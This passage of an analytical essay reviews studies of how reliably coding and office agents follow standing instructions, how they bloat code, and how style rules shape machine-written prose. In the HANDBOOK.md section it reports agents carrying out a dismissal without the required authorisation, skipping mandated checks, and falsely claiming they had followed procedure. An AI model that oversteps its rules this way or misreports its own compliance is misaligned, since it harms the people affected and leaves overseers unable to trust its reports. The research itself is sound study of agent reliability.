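The decline varied by task, though. On the analytics page, the odds of writing the comment fell 17% with each function, while there was no overall trend when agents added a login system. When a session had a lapse, the first one typically came around the fourth function, and the agent still wrote the comment in 55% of the functions after it. Agents seem to have applied the rule unreliably from early on rather than forgotten it. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis, so it is less certain than the four planned comparisons.

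An agent can follow a rule in most functions and still break it at least once in almost every session. The three larger tasks produced about 16 functions per session. The agent included the comment in about 62% of the functions, but McMillan's counts imply that it left the comment out at least once in 674 or more of those 690 sessions. If each session had become one commit, a script that gives one verdict per commit would have recorded the rule as almost never followed. So some of the "never followed" rules in real projects may be rules that agents follow most of the time.

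An instruction to add a meaningless comment is a poor stand-in for a quality rule. It is easier to understand than "keep the design simple", but it does nothing for the task, and an agent might take more care over a rule with a visible purpose. The models are also several versions old. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest one McMillan tested, complied in 82.0% of functions in the standard set-up when it produced code at all, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different settings. Current models may well do better. Still, the experiment shows that agents can fail to follow a clear, trivial instruction in a short file a third of the time when nothing prevents them from complying, which would refute premise 2 in its strict form.

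### Obedience without more solved tasks

Agents seem much more likely to follow an instruction when it concerns which tools to use. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without context files and logged what they did. When the file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. The file clearly changed the agents' behaviour, though these numbers don't show whether they used the tools every time they should have.

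Context files hardly changed whether agents solved the task. The researchers used 300 tasks from popular repositories and built 138 more from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files. They counted a task as solved if the tests passed. AI-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files did raise costs significantly, by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

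Gloaguen and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that context files generally reduce success, but the current version supports only the weaker claim that they don't reliably help. Khatri reached a similar result in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which compared giving the agent the whole file with pointing it to documents it could look up. Ghimire and Damian summarise the two studies as finding little or no gain in success at a higher cost.

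This is weaker evidence against context files than it seems, because tests don't check whether agents follow most of the instructions in them. If an agent follows an instruction to reuse `add_days`, the code becomes easier to maintain, but the tests pass either way. The result is evidence against the idea that context files make agents more capable, but we can learn little from it about whether they make the code better. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend context files for a project's unusual conventions.

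### How obedience makes a task harder

Part of the extra cost comes from work the instructions ask for. With a context file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Many context files also contain an overview of the codebase, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

Rules can also make a task harder by excluding some solutions. In the library example, an agent with no rules can write any function that returns the right date. An agent that must use `add_days` has to find that function, learn what input it expects and convert the loan date to that form. It can make a mistake at each step, and it can no longer use the sixty lines that would have passed the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues saw signs of this extra difficulty in GPT-5.2, which reasons at greater length about harder tasks. It wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning when it had a context file.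 They present this explanation as a hypothesis, since longer instructions may take more reasoning just to read.

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) provides more direct evidence from agents writing backend code, which runs on a server. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points as the task imposed more structural constraints, such as required layers or ways of accessing data. A layer rule might require the code that handles web requests to query the database only through another part of the program.

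A drop of that size is a problem for relying on instructions, because architecture rules are among those that matter most for maintainability. If adding them makes the program more likely to fail, a team that writes better instructions may get better-organised code that works less often. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the rules are bad, since human programmers also find it harder to work within a prescribed structure, and teams accept the difficulty because later changes become easier. But a programmer who can't make the required structure work can ask a colleague whether to relax it, which an agent in an autonomous run can't do.

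Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by writing code that works but breaks the rule. *SWE-Gate* (2026) pairs each bug with a constraint on how the agent may repair it, and tests the repair and the constraint separately. GPT-5.5 produced 227 repairs that fixed the bug, but 67 of them (29.5%) violated the constraint. Across the four models tested, 644 repairs fixed the bug, but 221 of them violated the constraint and would have been accepted on the functional tests alone.

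Some rules may avoid this trade-off. Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Such a rule reduces the agent's work, while a required architecture adds to it, so the number of rules in a file is a poor guide to how severe the trade-off will be.

### A hundred pages of office rules

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder case than a context file of a few hundred words, giving them company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The tasks were office work rather than software, but as in autonomous coding, the agent received a short request and a long document of standing rules, and had no human help until it finished. Each of the 65 tasks had its own version of a handbook, with different limits and people in charge, so the agent couldn't rely on a version it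 had seen before. Programs checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task, covering both required and forbidden actions.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts. A month earlier, the best score was 21.9%, by Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score by two points, made no difference for GPT-5.5, and slightly lowered GLM 5.2's score.

Panavas and colleagues read the failed attempts and found that most followed one of four patterns. Agents let a request override a standing rule, ran a required check but ignored the result, skipped the check, or falsely reported at the end that they had complied.

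The first pattern appeared in a task where only two named people could authorise a dismissal. An executive who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee at once. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead. In another task, the handbook forbade using laboratory results more than six months old. Without opening the file, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a result that was one day too old, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

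False reports of compliance matter most when agents work unsupervised. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed attempt ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the rules, often citing the very sections it had violated. Ending a context file with an instruction to confirm compliance is therefore unlikely to help, and teams need evidence from somewhere other than the agent's own summary.

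This may happen less often in software work than in the benchmark. Several of the benchmark's tasks were designed so that the right action was to stop, and orders to break a rule are probably rarer in a code repository than in these inboxes. But requests do conflict with standing rules in repositories, for instance when a developer writes "fix this today" and the context file requires a slow procedure for changing the database.

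### Many turns and changing requirements

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for code. In this benchmark, an agent builds a program over about seven turns, with a context file and a new message from the user at each turn. The user's messages are written in advance, so nobody corrects the agent when it goes wrong. An average turn has 13 constraints on the code, the files and the way the agent works.

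GLM-5.2 did best of eleven models, satisfying 80.4% of the constraints, but it satisfied all of them in only 12.7% of turns. Some of the paper's authors work at Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, but Claude Opus 4.6 was close behind, with 78.6% of constraints satisfied and 8.7% of turns fully compliant. The software around the model also made a difference, as GLM-5.2's share of fully compliant turns fell to 6.7% when it ran in OpenCode instead of Claude Code.

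Every model got worse at satisfying constraints as the session went on. GLM-5.2 satisfied 85.8% of constraints in the first two turns and 76.1% in turns nine and ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.6% to 58.2%. Only the longer projects reached the last turns, and those projects may have been harder, which could explain some of the decline. Still, the decline is consistent with McMillan's finding, and both are relevant to premise 3 as well as premise 2.

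The decline was smaller for rules in the context file than for rules in the user's messages, which is a reason to put lasting rules in the file. Agents also had more trouble when a message replaced an earlier rule than when it added a new one. Someone who changes the library's loan period from three weeks to four during a session should therefore check that the old number is gone.

Agents almost always used the right text encoding and put files in the right place. They did much worse on constraints involving exact quantities, coordination of several steps of work, and naming and programming style across the whole project. The style constraints include limits on over-engineering, which are similar to an instruction to keep the design simple. This is an early sign that agents do worse on some of the rules that matter most for quality, though whether instructions can stop them from writing unnecessary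 code is a separate question.

The benchmark is artificial, since a language model wrote most of the constraints into the tasks, and few real users would impose a limit on comment length and a rule about file backups in the same message. But people checked the instructions for contradictions, and the automatic grading of constraints agreed with human graders about 92% of the time, so unclear rules and bad grading probably don't explain most of the failures.

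### Fifty rules at once

With 20 rules and 95% compliance on each, an agent follows all of them in about 36% of tasks. With 50 rules and 98% compliance the share is about the same, if lapses on one rule again have no bearing on the others:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

If an agent followed each of 50 rules in about 98% of tasks, a rate most developers would be happy with, it would still break at least one rule in nearly two-thirds of tasks, assuming it breaks rules independently of one another. To follow all 50 rules in 90% of tasks, it would need to follow each in about 99.8%.

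Suppose an agent is given 100 rules and breaks each one, independently of the others, in an average of one task out of 100. It will follow all the rules in about 37% of tasks. The figure is about the same for 1,000 rules that are each broken in one task out of 1,000, so a more reliable agent won't complete a larger share of tasks without breaking a rule if the team adds rules as fast as the agent improves.

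Fifty rules would be a lot for one file. The files Voria and colleagues studied averaged 24 candidate instructions, of which 14 were explicit and prescribed a concrete action. A 98% compliance rate, however, is well above most of the rates researchers have measured.

Treating lapses as independent is a simplification, and the share of tasks in which an agent follows every rule can be very different without it. If the agent follows each of 50 rules in 98% of tasks, the lapses could all fall in the same 2% of tasks, leaving the other 98% fully compliant. They could also be spread so that every task has exactly one lapse and none is fully compliant. Lapses tend to fall together when some tasks are harder than others or when the agent never opens the file that contains the rules. They spread out when rules conflict, as when a limit on the size of a change leaves no room for the tests that another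 rule requires.

The benchmarks suggest that lapses usually cluster in the same turns. If GLM-5.2's lapses in MTAC-IFBench had been independent, a compliance rate of 80.4% on 13 constraints would have produced about 6% fully compliant turns, but the actual figure was 12.7%. Some of the difference arises because compliance is higher in early turns than in late ones, so lapses cluster in the late turns.

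HANDBOOK.md allows another rough test, because Panavas and colleagues also counted attempts that missed at most one criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 met every criterion in 21.9% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 21.5%. If the 12.7 criteria per task were equally difficult and independent, about 57% of each model's attempts would have missed at most one. The actual shares were about 46% for Opus 4.8 and 32% for GPT-5.5. When these models failed, they tended to break several rules together, especially GPT-5.5.

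So the calculation probably underestimates how many tasks are fully compliant and overestimates how well agents follow the rules in the rest. Two agents with the same average can also be very different to work with. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), where agents build games, GPT-5.6 Sol passed more of one main group of checks than Claude Opus 5 (91.3% against 90.4%) but met every requirement in fewer tasks (21 against 24, out of 47). Even GPT-6 Astra, which passed 93.2% of those checks, met every requirement in only 26 tasks.

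None of these studies measures how compliance with one rule changes as the number of rules grows. McMillan's longer files didn't weaken compliance with the rule about comments, but the experiment measured only that rule, and the added lines were padding. In MTAC-IFBench, later turns probably have more constraints because earlier ones stay in force, but the session is also longer by then. Dente and colleagues did add constraints, but the 27-point drop is in tests passed, not in rules followed. A direct experiment would give agents the same task with 5, 20 and 50 relevant rules, and measure compliance with the five rules that all three versions share. If compliance fell as rules were added, the calculation above would be too optimistic, because it assumes that adding rules doesn't affect compliance with the existing ones.

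The pattern that Voria and colleagues found is a special case. If an agent always follows 49 rules and never follows the 50th, its average compliance is still 98%, but none of its results fully comply. That is worse than if lapses were independent, when 36% of results would fully comply, but it is easier to fix because a developer can rewrite that rule or have a program enforce it.

Some lapses also matter more than others. A missing comment might delay a reviewer by a few seconds, while an import that breaks the architecture could justify rejecting the change. If only 10 of the 50 rules are that important, an agent that follows each rule 98% of the time, with independent lapses, follows all ten in 82% of tasks. A team could also have programs enforce forty of the rules and leave the other ten to the agent. But those ten would mostly be judgement criteria, which agents may follow less reliably.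 At 80% compliance with each, the agent would satisfy all ten in only 11% of tasks.

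## Why agents write more code than the task needs

"Keep the design simple" is a criterion that requires judgement, and writing too much code can easily break it. Bloat is code that a developer could delete or shorten without losing anything the task needs. It can pass every test and satisfy every checkable rule in a context file. It starts in individual changes and builds up over repeated ones.

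### Four forms of bloat

The sixty-line `due_date` function duplicates logic that the codebase already had in `add_days`. The same task could produce bloat in other ways. An agent might write a helper, `get_loan_period`, that only returns 21 and has no caller except `due_date`. It might add a check for loans without a date, although the database already rejects such loans. Or it might make edits nobody requested, such as reformatting the rest of the file or adding an option to show the date in other formats.

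Each reader spends a few extra seconds on an unnecessary helper function. Duplicated logic can cause a bug years later, when someone changes one copy and misses the other. Even when unrequested edits are good code, a reviewer has to read them, and any of them can break working code.

People can disagree about what counts as bloat. The check for a missing date is unnecessary if every loan goes through the database's rules, but sensible if an old import script bypasses them. A line count can't identify bloat on its own, since tests and comments also lengthen a change and are often worth having.

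### The padding that could never run

One programmer's experience with a frontier model shows how easily bloat gets through. The job was a simple change that mostly mirrored existing functionality, and the model wrote just over 200 lines for it. Among them was a 24-line function that makes text supplied by a user safe to put in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that computers exchange when they request and send web pages. It worked roughly like this:

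```text
1. Delete control characters (codes 0 to 31, and 127).
2. Replace slashes and backslashes with underscores.
3. For every character that isn't a letter, a digit or an allowed sign:
       write "%" and the code of each of its bytes in hexadecimal;
       if a code has only one digit, put a 0 in front of it.
```

Hexadecimal is base 16, so only the codes 0 to 15 have a single digit. Step 1 has already deleted the characters with those codes, and the bytes of accented letters and other non-English characters are all 128 or more, so the padding in the last line can never run.

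The model had also written tests, which covered every edge case the programmer cared about, and the code passed them. The programmer thought the function looked a little clumsy but accepted it. Then the project's automatic checks failed, because one of them requires the tests to run every statement in the code, and no test could run the padding.

The programmer replaced the hand-written encoder with a library function that encodes text for web addresses. Deleting the padding would have satisfied the check, but step 3 would then have been correct only because of step 1, and anyone who later relaxed the filter would have got malformed output from code they hadn't touched. The version with the library function had nine lines and was slightly worse in one respect, because the function encodes some characters unnecessarily.

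The rewrite saved 15 lines, about 8% of the whole change but nearly two-thirds of the function. The 8% comes from only one case, and it is a lower limit because the programmer didn't rewrite the rest of the change in the same way. For leading models on easy tasks, the programmer guesses the figure is about 10%, but hasn't measured it.

Accepting the function was reasonable because it was self-contained, so anyone could replace it later without touching other code. The coverage check caught the function mostly by luck, since the check looks for code that the tests don't run, and the tests did run most of the lines that the programmer removed. If the model had left out the padding, the other unnecessary lines would have gone into the product.

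### What researchers have measured in public code

Three of the main studies are not independent of one another because they all use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five commercial agents opened in public repositories. The agents they studied date from December 2024 to July 2025.

Reviewers' deletions give one indication of how much unneeded code agents write. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) followed 12,343 Python functions that agents had added in pull requests that were later merged. Developers deleted 323 of them (2.6%) before merging, but they merged about three-quarters of the pull requests without any revision. In the pull requests they did revise, they deleted 9.9% of the functions.

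Neither figure measures the rate of bloat, because developers sometimes delete a function when the requirements change, and unnecessary functions survive when nobody looks for them. The study also counts only whole functions, so it would have missed the header example, where the excess code was inside a function that the task needed.

Watanabe and colleagues then trained a program to predict the deletions from features such as a function's length, its complexity and the number of words in its name. Given one deleted and one surviving function, it rated the deleted one as more likely to be deleted 87.1% of the time. It flagged 82.5% of the deleted functions, but deletions are so rare that developers had deleted only 4.9% of the functions it flagged. It could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but a team couldn't use it to delete code automatically.

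Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for duplicated logic in 617 pull requests to crewAI, the repository with the most pull requests in the dataset. They used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists even if the wording of the code differs. Each pull request then got a score:

redundancy = the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one

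Agents' average score was 0.287, which is 1.87 times the human average of 0.153. The result comes from one repository, and similar functions aren't always duplicates. The score also depends on the single closest match, so a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a high score than one that adds two. Even so, the gap is large, and agents and people hardly differed on conventional measures such as length and complexity. A team that monitors only those measures could miss the duplication.

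Agents also differ from one another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from the five agents with 4,027 from people.

| Who wrote it | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged changes reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 11.4% |
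| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 11.5% |

Claude Code's median change was more than nine times as long as the human one, while those of Codex and Devin were only slightly longer. These lengths can't be used to rank the agents by bloat, because developers chose which agent to use for each job and may have given Claude Code the large ones. Claude Code's share of reverted (later undone) changes was also statistically indistinguishable from the human share. Codex and Devin made changes of about the same size, but Codex's share of reverted changes was clearly lower than the human share and Devin's was clearly higher.

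One of Kraishan's measures of follow-up work makes bloated changes look better, because it divides the number of later commits to the most-changed file by the number of lines in the original change. Claude Code had the lowest score, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines, against 5.3 for people. But if an agent doubled the length of a change with useless code and the number of later commits stayed the same, its score would halve. Without the division, the files Claude Code changed had only negligibly fewer later commits than those people changed.

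*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) links the length of agent-written code to code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design without being bugs, such as one class that does nearly everything. The researchers had MetaGPT, a system of several cooperating agents, build five applications from four successively longer lists of requirements, then used a program to count the smells. The number of architectural smells, which concern how the parts of a program depend on each other, rose almost in step with the lines of code (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ordering).

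Zhu and colleagues call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", but they counted total smells rather than smells per line. A longer program has more places for a smell to occur, so it would tend to have more of them even if its code were no worse. The correlation confirms that large programs written by agents have more problems to fix, but it doesn't establish that extra length makes the design worse. It also comes from only one agent system running one model.

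### Possible causes, mostly untested

The studies above record bloat but did not experimentally test its causes, so the proposed explanations are at best consistent with the data.

Training rewards are probably the most popular explanation. Suppose a company trains a model by letting it attempt programming tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass the tests. An unnecessary check then costs the model nothing, while a missing one can cost it the whole reward. Such a model should learn to handle every case it can think of, including impossible ones. Huang and colleagues suggest a related cause, that training on people's ratings favours code that looks helpful at a glance. (Ratings may also favour longer prose.)

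Some of Zhu and colleagues' results fit the first idea. They gave five models 90 programming-contest problems, and the largest version of Qwen3-Coder produced 11 overlong functions, compared with one in the human solutions and none from the smaller Llama 3.3. Even on problems that no model could solve, the larger models wrote long functions full of special cases. But the small models' failed attempts were often short because they barely addressed the problem, so the difference may come from ability rather than rewards. The link to training remains conjecture. Testing it would require training the same model twice, once with a penalty for unnecessary code and once without.

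A simpler possible explanation for duplicated logic is that an agent sees only the files it opens. It can't reuse `add_days` if it never finds it. This would lead to the kind of redundancy that Huang and colleagues measured, but they didn't record which files the agents had read, so an agent that never saw the existing function would get the same score as one that saw it and ignored it.

Watanabe and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether developers would keep a short function that reformats a list of records. GPT-4o predicted that they would, and praised its type annotations and clear names, but the developers had deleted it. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that language models confuse well-written code with necessary code. However, GPT-4o was given only the function's text, which wasn't enough for anyone to tell whether the rest of the program needed it.

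Seeing only part of the codebase can't explain the needless checking in the header function, because the filter that made it redundant was a few lines away in the same function. Giving agents a better view of the codebase might therefore reduce duplication but not needless checks.

Another proposed cause is that agents prefer adding code to restructuring what exists. In Huang and colleagues' larger sample, agents and people added about the same number of lines per changed file (23.8 and 23.0), but agents removed fewer (16.6 against 25.5), as this explanation predicts. But the difference in ordinary lines removed was not marked as statistically significant, and people may have taken on more of the clean-up jobs.

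Following instructions could also lead an agent to write more code than the task needs. Suppose the library's code already has a function that computes due dates for books, and the task is to add one for films. The tidiest solution is to give the existing function a second input for the loan period. The instruction "do not refactor unrelated code" prevents unrequested edits, but it may also lead the agent to treat that function as off limits and write a near-copy.

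The last explanation, also conjecture, is that models learn from code without learning whether it caused problems later. A file in the training data looks the same whether its duplicated function caused three bugs the next year or none. But public repositories include their histories, so a model could in principle learn from the later repairs. Whether it does depends on how a company prepares the data and whether the training connects a repair to the decision that made it necessary.

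### Seventeen million lines of proof

The best-known recent example of correct but very long output is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the Lean community blog.

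Volunteers started trimming the proof at once, but little of its code was unused. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that tools that delete code the final theorem doesn't depend on could remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version didn't compile. The final argument took up 6.6% of the proof. The rest built what that argument needed, including established mathematical theories that Lean's library lacked. By 26 November the volunteers had cut the total by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines, according to *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026).

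Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, had released a far shorter version the day before, produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines, and the readable edition has about 300,000. By Sernau's count the original had about 15 million, so the compact edition is nearly 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original, and all of the checks had passed by 26 November.

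Jay reports, based on the project's own description, that Claude wrote all of the new Lean code and its documentation, while people gave direction and advice. Sernau disclosed only part of the method. The original had nested definitions spread across more than 175,000 files. Sernau expanded them into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result into definitions again. This exposed repetition that the boundaries between files had hidden. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

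Deleting code and replacing it are very different ways to remove bloat. The volunteers' clean-up tools looked for unused lines, while most of the excess was in lines that the proof used but did not need. In the header function, deleting the padding would have saved a line or so, while replacing the encoder saved fifteen. The readable edition also soon reached a plateau. After contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes in about two days, it still had about 480,000 lines by Dehaye's count, including comments and blank lines.

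The case counts against the idea that models write long code because they can't write anything shorter. Lean accepts valid proofs of any length. When people made a shorter proof the goal, the same family of models found a much shorter one. But Claude started the second attempt with a complete, correct proof, so the result doesn't show that an instruction to be brief would have worked on the first attempt.

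Ordinary software is also harder to shorten safely than a Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a shorter proof establishes the same theorem, so a mistake in the rewriting can't go unnoticed. Most programs have only tests to check them, and a rewrite can pass every test while changing behavior that no test covers.

The shortest version is not always the best one to work with. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, and its makers wrote it that way so people could follow it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes a result's "right proof" from its "first proof". Dehaye, who has published on the Riemann zeta function, finds the new proof much shorter but still not elegant.

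### Instructions against over-engineering

Zhu and colleagues concluded that more detailed prompts don't prevent bad structure, but their evidence is too weak to seriously damage the case for instructions. In their experiment with five applications, the more detailed prompts asked for more features. The prompts for a road-crossing game, for example, added rising difficulty, then a menu of levels, then coins to spend on new characters. All of them gave much the same guidance on design, which was to write object-oriented code in separate modules. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about whether explaining the design better would help.

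On the contest problems, Zhu and colleagues also tested a longer prompt with coding standards. It raised the number of overlong functions from 11 to 13 for the largest Qwen model and from 5 to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the prompt told the models to put the core logic inside a single function called `solution`, so the long functions may partly result from following that instruction. The prompt also set no explicit limit on length, which Zhu and colleagues suggest may explain the result.

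Their preliminary trials suggest that instructions help. Without guidance on architecture, the agents often put everything into one script or one giant class, so the researchers added a requirement to use modules. The agents then split the code into files but scattered related behaviour among them, which followed the wording of the instruction but missed its purpose. In *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, Velasco, Rodríguez-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) also found that prompt design and model architecture strongly affect how likely a model is to produce code smells.

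Anthropic offers prompt wording that developers can use to limit unnecessary code. The *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model to make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary, and to leave out extra options and handling for errors that can't happen. The version in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also warns against needless helpers and designing for hypothetical future requirements. A model can try to follow these instructions while looking only at its own change, but to avoid duplicating logic it also has to search the codebase.

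The right wording may depend on the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, refers developers to separate guides for each model and lists task scope as a point on which some of them differ. It advises developers to rerun their own tests before applying a technique measured on one model to another.

In July 2026 Anthropic went further and cut over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic had previously told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. It now tells the model to match the surrounding code in comments, naming and style. Anthropic explained that the fixed rule was wrong for some users and some complex code, and that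 newer models could judge for themselves.

This is some evidence that capable models need fewer rules, but the article doesn't mention whether the models' code became longer or shorter. Coding evaluations that mainly run tests would not detect a change in length. In a codebase that is already bloated, an agent that follows the advice to match the surrounding code would also write more bloated code.

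To test the advice directly, researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without the passage on over-engineering, then have reviewers mark unnecessary lines without knowing which agents had seen the passage. They would also need to check for missing features and new bugs, since an agent can shorten its code by leaving out something useful. The nearest result so far is discouraging, because agents had trouble with style constraints in MTAC-IFBench, including limits on over-engineering.

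The header function shows why such instructions are hard to follow. "Don't handle cases that can't happen" would have ruled out the padding only if the model had worked out that the case couldn't happen. The model would then have had to decide what to do about it. The Fable 5 instruction to trust the guarantees of internal code suggests deleting the padding and relying on the filter, but the programmer rejected that solution because it would have made one part of the function depend silently on another.

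Anthropic's advice can also conflict with what maintainers want. The passage for Opus 4.5 limits the agent to changes that are requested or clearly necessary, while FrontierCode's "thoroughness" criteria can require fixes not mentioned in the task. An agent could satisfy both by treating such a fix as clearly necessary, but the passage doesn't specify which fixes qualify.

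## What instructions do for the quality of prose

Prose is a useful comparison for premise 2 because it has no test suite. If someone asks a model to be concise and it pads the essay anyway, only a reader can tell. Researchers have therefore asked trained readers to mark faults in machine-written text, and have tried various instructions to see which faults go away.

### What expert readers object to

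In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 trained creative writers edited 1,057 passages of fiction and non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers could rewrite or delete any stretch of text and assign its fault to one of seven categories. They made 8,035 edits.

| Fault | What it looks like | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28% |
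| Poor sentence structure | run-on sentences, missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | stating what the reader can already infer | 18% |
| Cliché | comparisons worn out by overuse | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of detail, inconsistent tense | overwrought or vague description, shifts between past and present | 17% together |

Some habits are visible only across many passages. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the passages, and the writers edited 54% of the phrases built like "a mix of pride and". One such phrase does little harm, but people who read a lot of machine-written text soon recognise the pattern.

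Three of the writers edited the same 50 passages, and the overlap between the stretches they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. They sometimes objected to the same words for different reasons. For example, one labeled a simile about numbers and a riddle as a cliché, while another deleted it as redundant.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with copy-editors who marked news articles and short answers. The overlap between pairs of editors was 0.64 to 0.80, though this measure doesn't correct for chance. The editors hardly agreed on whether a whole text was "slop". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from -0.12 to 0.11. Kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is rare, but a measure that allows for this reached only 0.21. An instruction like "don't write slop" therefore gives a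 model very little guidance, whereas "delete any sentence that repeats the one before it" describes a fault that editors can point to.

### Rules a program can count

Length is the easiest property of prose to check. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words, giving the length as an exact target, a maximum or a minimum. For exact targets, the score depends on the deviation d, which is the difference between the actual and requested length divided by the requested length:

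score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2d) if the text is too long

A model asked for 200 words would score 37 for writing 160 and 67 for writing 240. The benchmark penalizes excess less because a user can delete it, although choosing what to delete takes work.

Only three models reached 60 on exact length targets, and the best, o3-mini, scored 75.4. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the models' inability to judge how many words they had written. These models are now old, and an agent that can run commands could count the words and revise. The models did much better on maximum lengths, where 19 scored above 90. This is encouraging because a maximum is the natural rule against padding, but a model can also meet it by leaving out useful content.

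ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes after users asked it to stop, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it now complied if users put the rule in their custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. His post gave no compliance rate, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warned that the same request in an ordinary prompt might still fail.

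Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, tested twelve models a few months later and found that some still used em dashes after an explicit ban. In the main experiment, Freeburg told the models to write flowing prose without headings, bullet points or bold text. Eleven models complied completely and the twelfth almost did, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 10.62 without the instruction. This broke no rule, since the instruction didn't mention dashes. Freeburg suggests that the dash serves some of the same purposes as the forbidden formatting, which is plausible but unproven. The count is a poor measure of quality, since eight published human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words.

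Banned phrases raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared machine-written stories with human writing and found that some phrases appeared more than 1,000 times as often in the machine-written stories. They consider listing forbidden words in the prompt a weak remedy that may backfire, so they enforced the ban with a program. When a listed phrase appears as the model writes, the program goes back to where the phrase began, makes that opening less likely and has the model choose again. This removed every listed phrase, but long lists slowed the model by 69% to 96%. Training the model against the phrases avoided the slowdown but removed 83% to 92% of them.

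GPT-5's rating of the writing hardly changed after that training. It was 67.8 out of 100 before and 67.3 to 68.9 after, depending on the length of the list. Paech and colleagues present this as a success, because other methods of suppression made the writing worse. But if the stock phrases had been most of the problem, removing nine-tenths of them should have raised the rating. A human judge might have noticed a bigger difference.

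### Asking for plain and concise writing

Style instructions require more judgement, and the evidence on them is weaker. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu prompted the models to write simply and avoid clichés and ornamental language, but the writers in their study still found plenty of both. We can't tell how much the instruction helped, because the study didn't test any models without it.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) compared prompts. When instructed to include specific details, avoid formulaic structures and vary their sentences, models produced text with fewer repetitive sentence patterns. People found this text harder to identify as machine-written, but some formulaic expressions remained.

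A much more detailed instruction also fell short. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers paid expert readers to list the signs by which they recognised machine-written articles, then turned the lists into a guidebook with explanations and examples. They told o1-pro to avoid those signs. Many automatic detectors did considerably worse on the resulting articles, but the experts as a group still recognised them as machine-written. This doesn't show that the articles were poor, since recognisable writing isn't necessarily bad.

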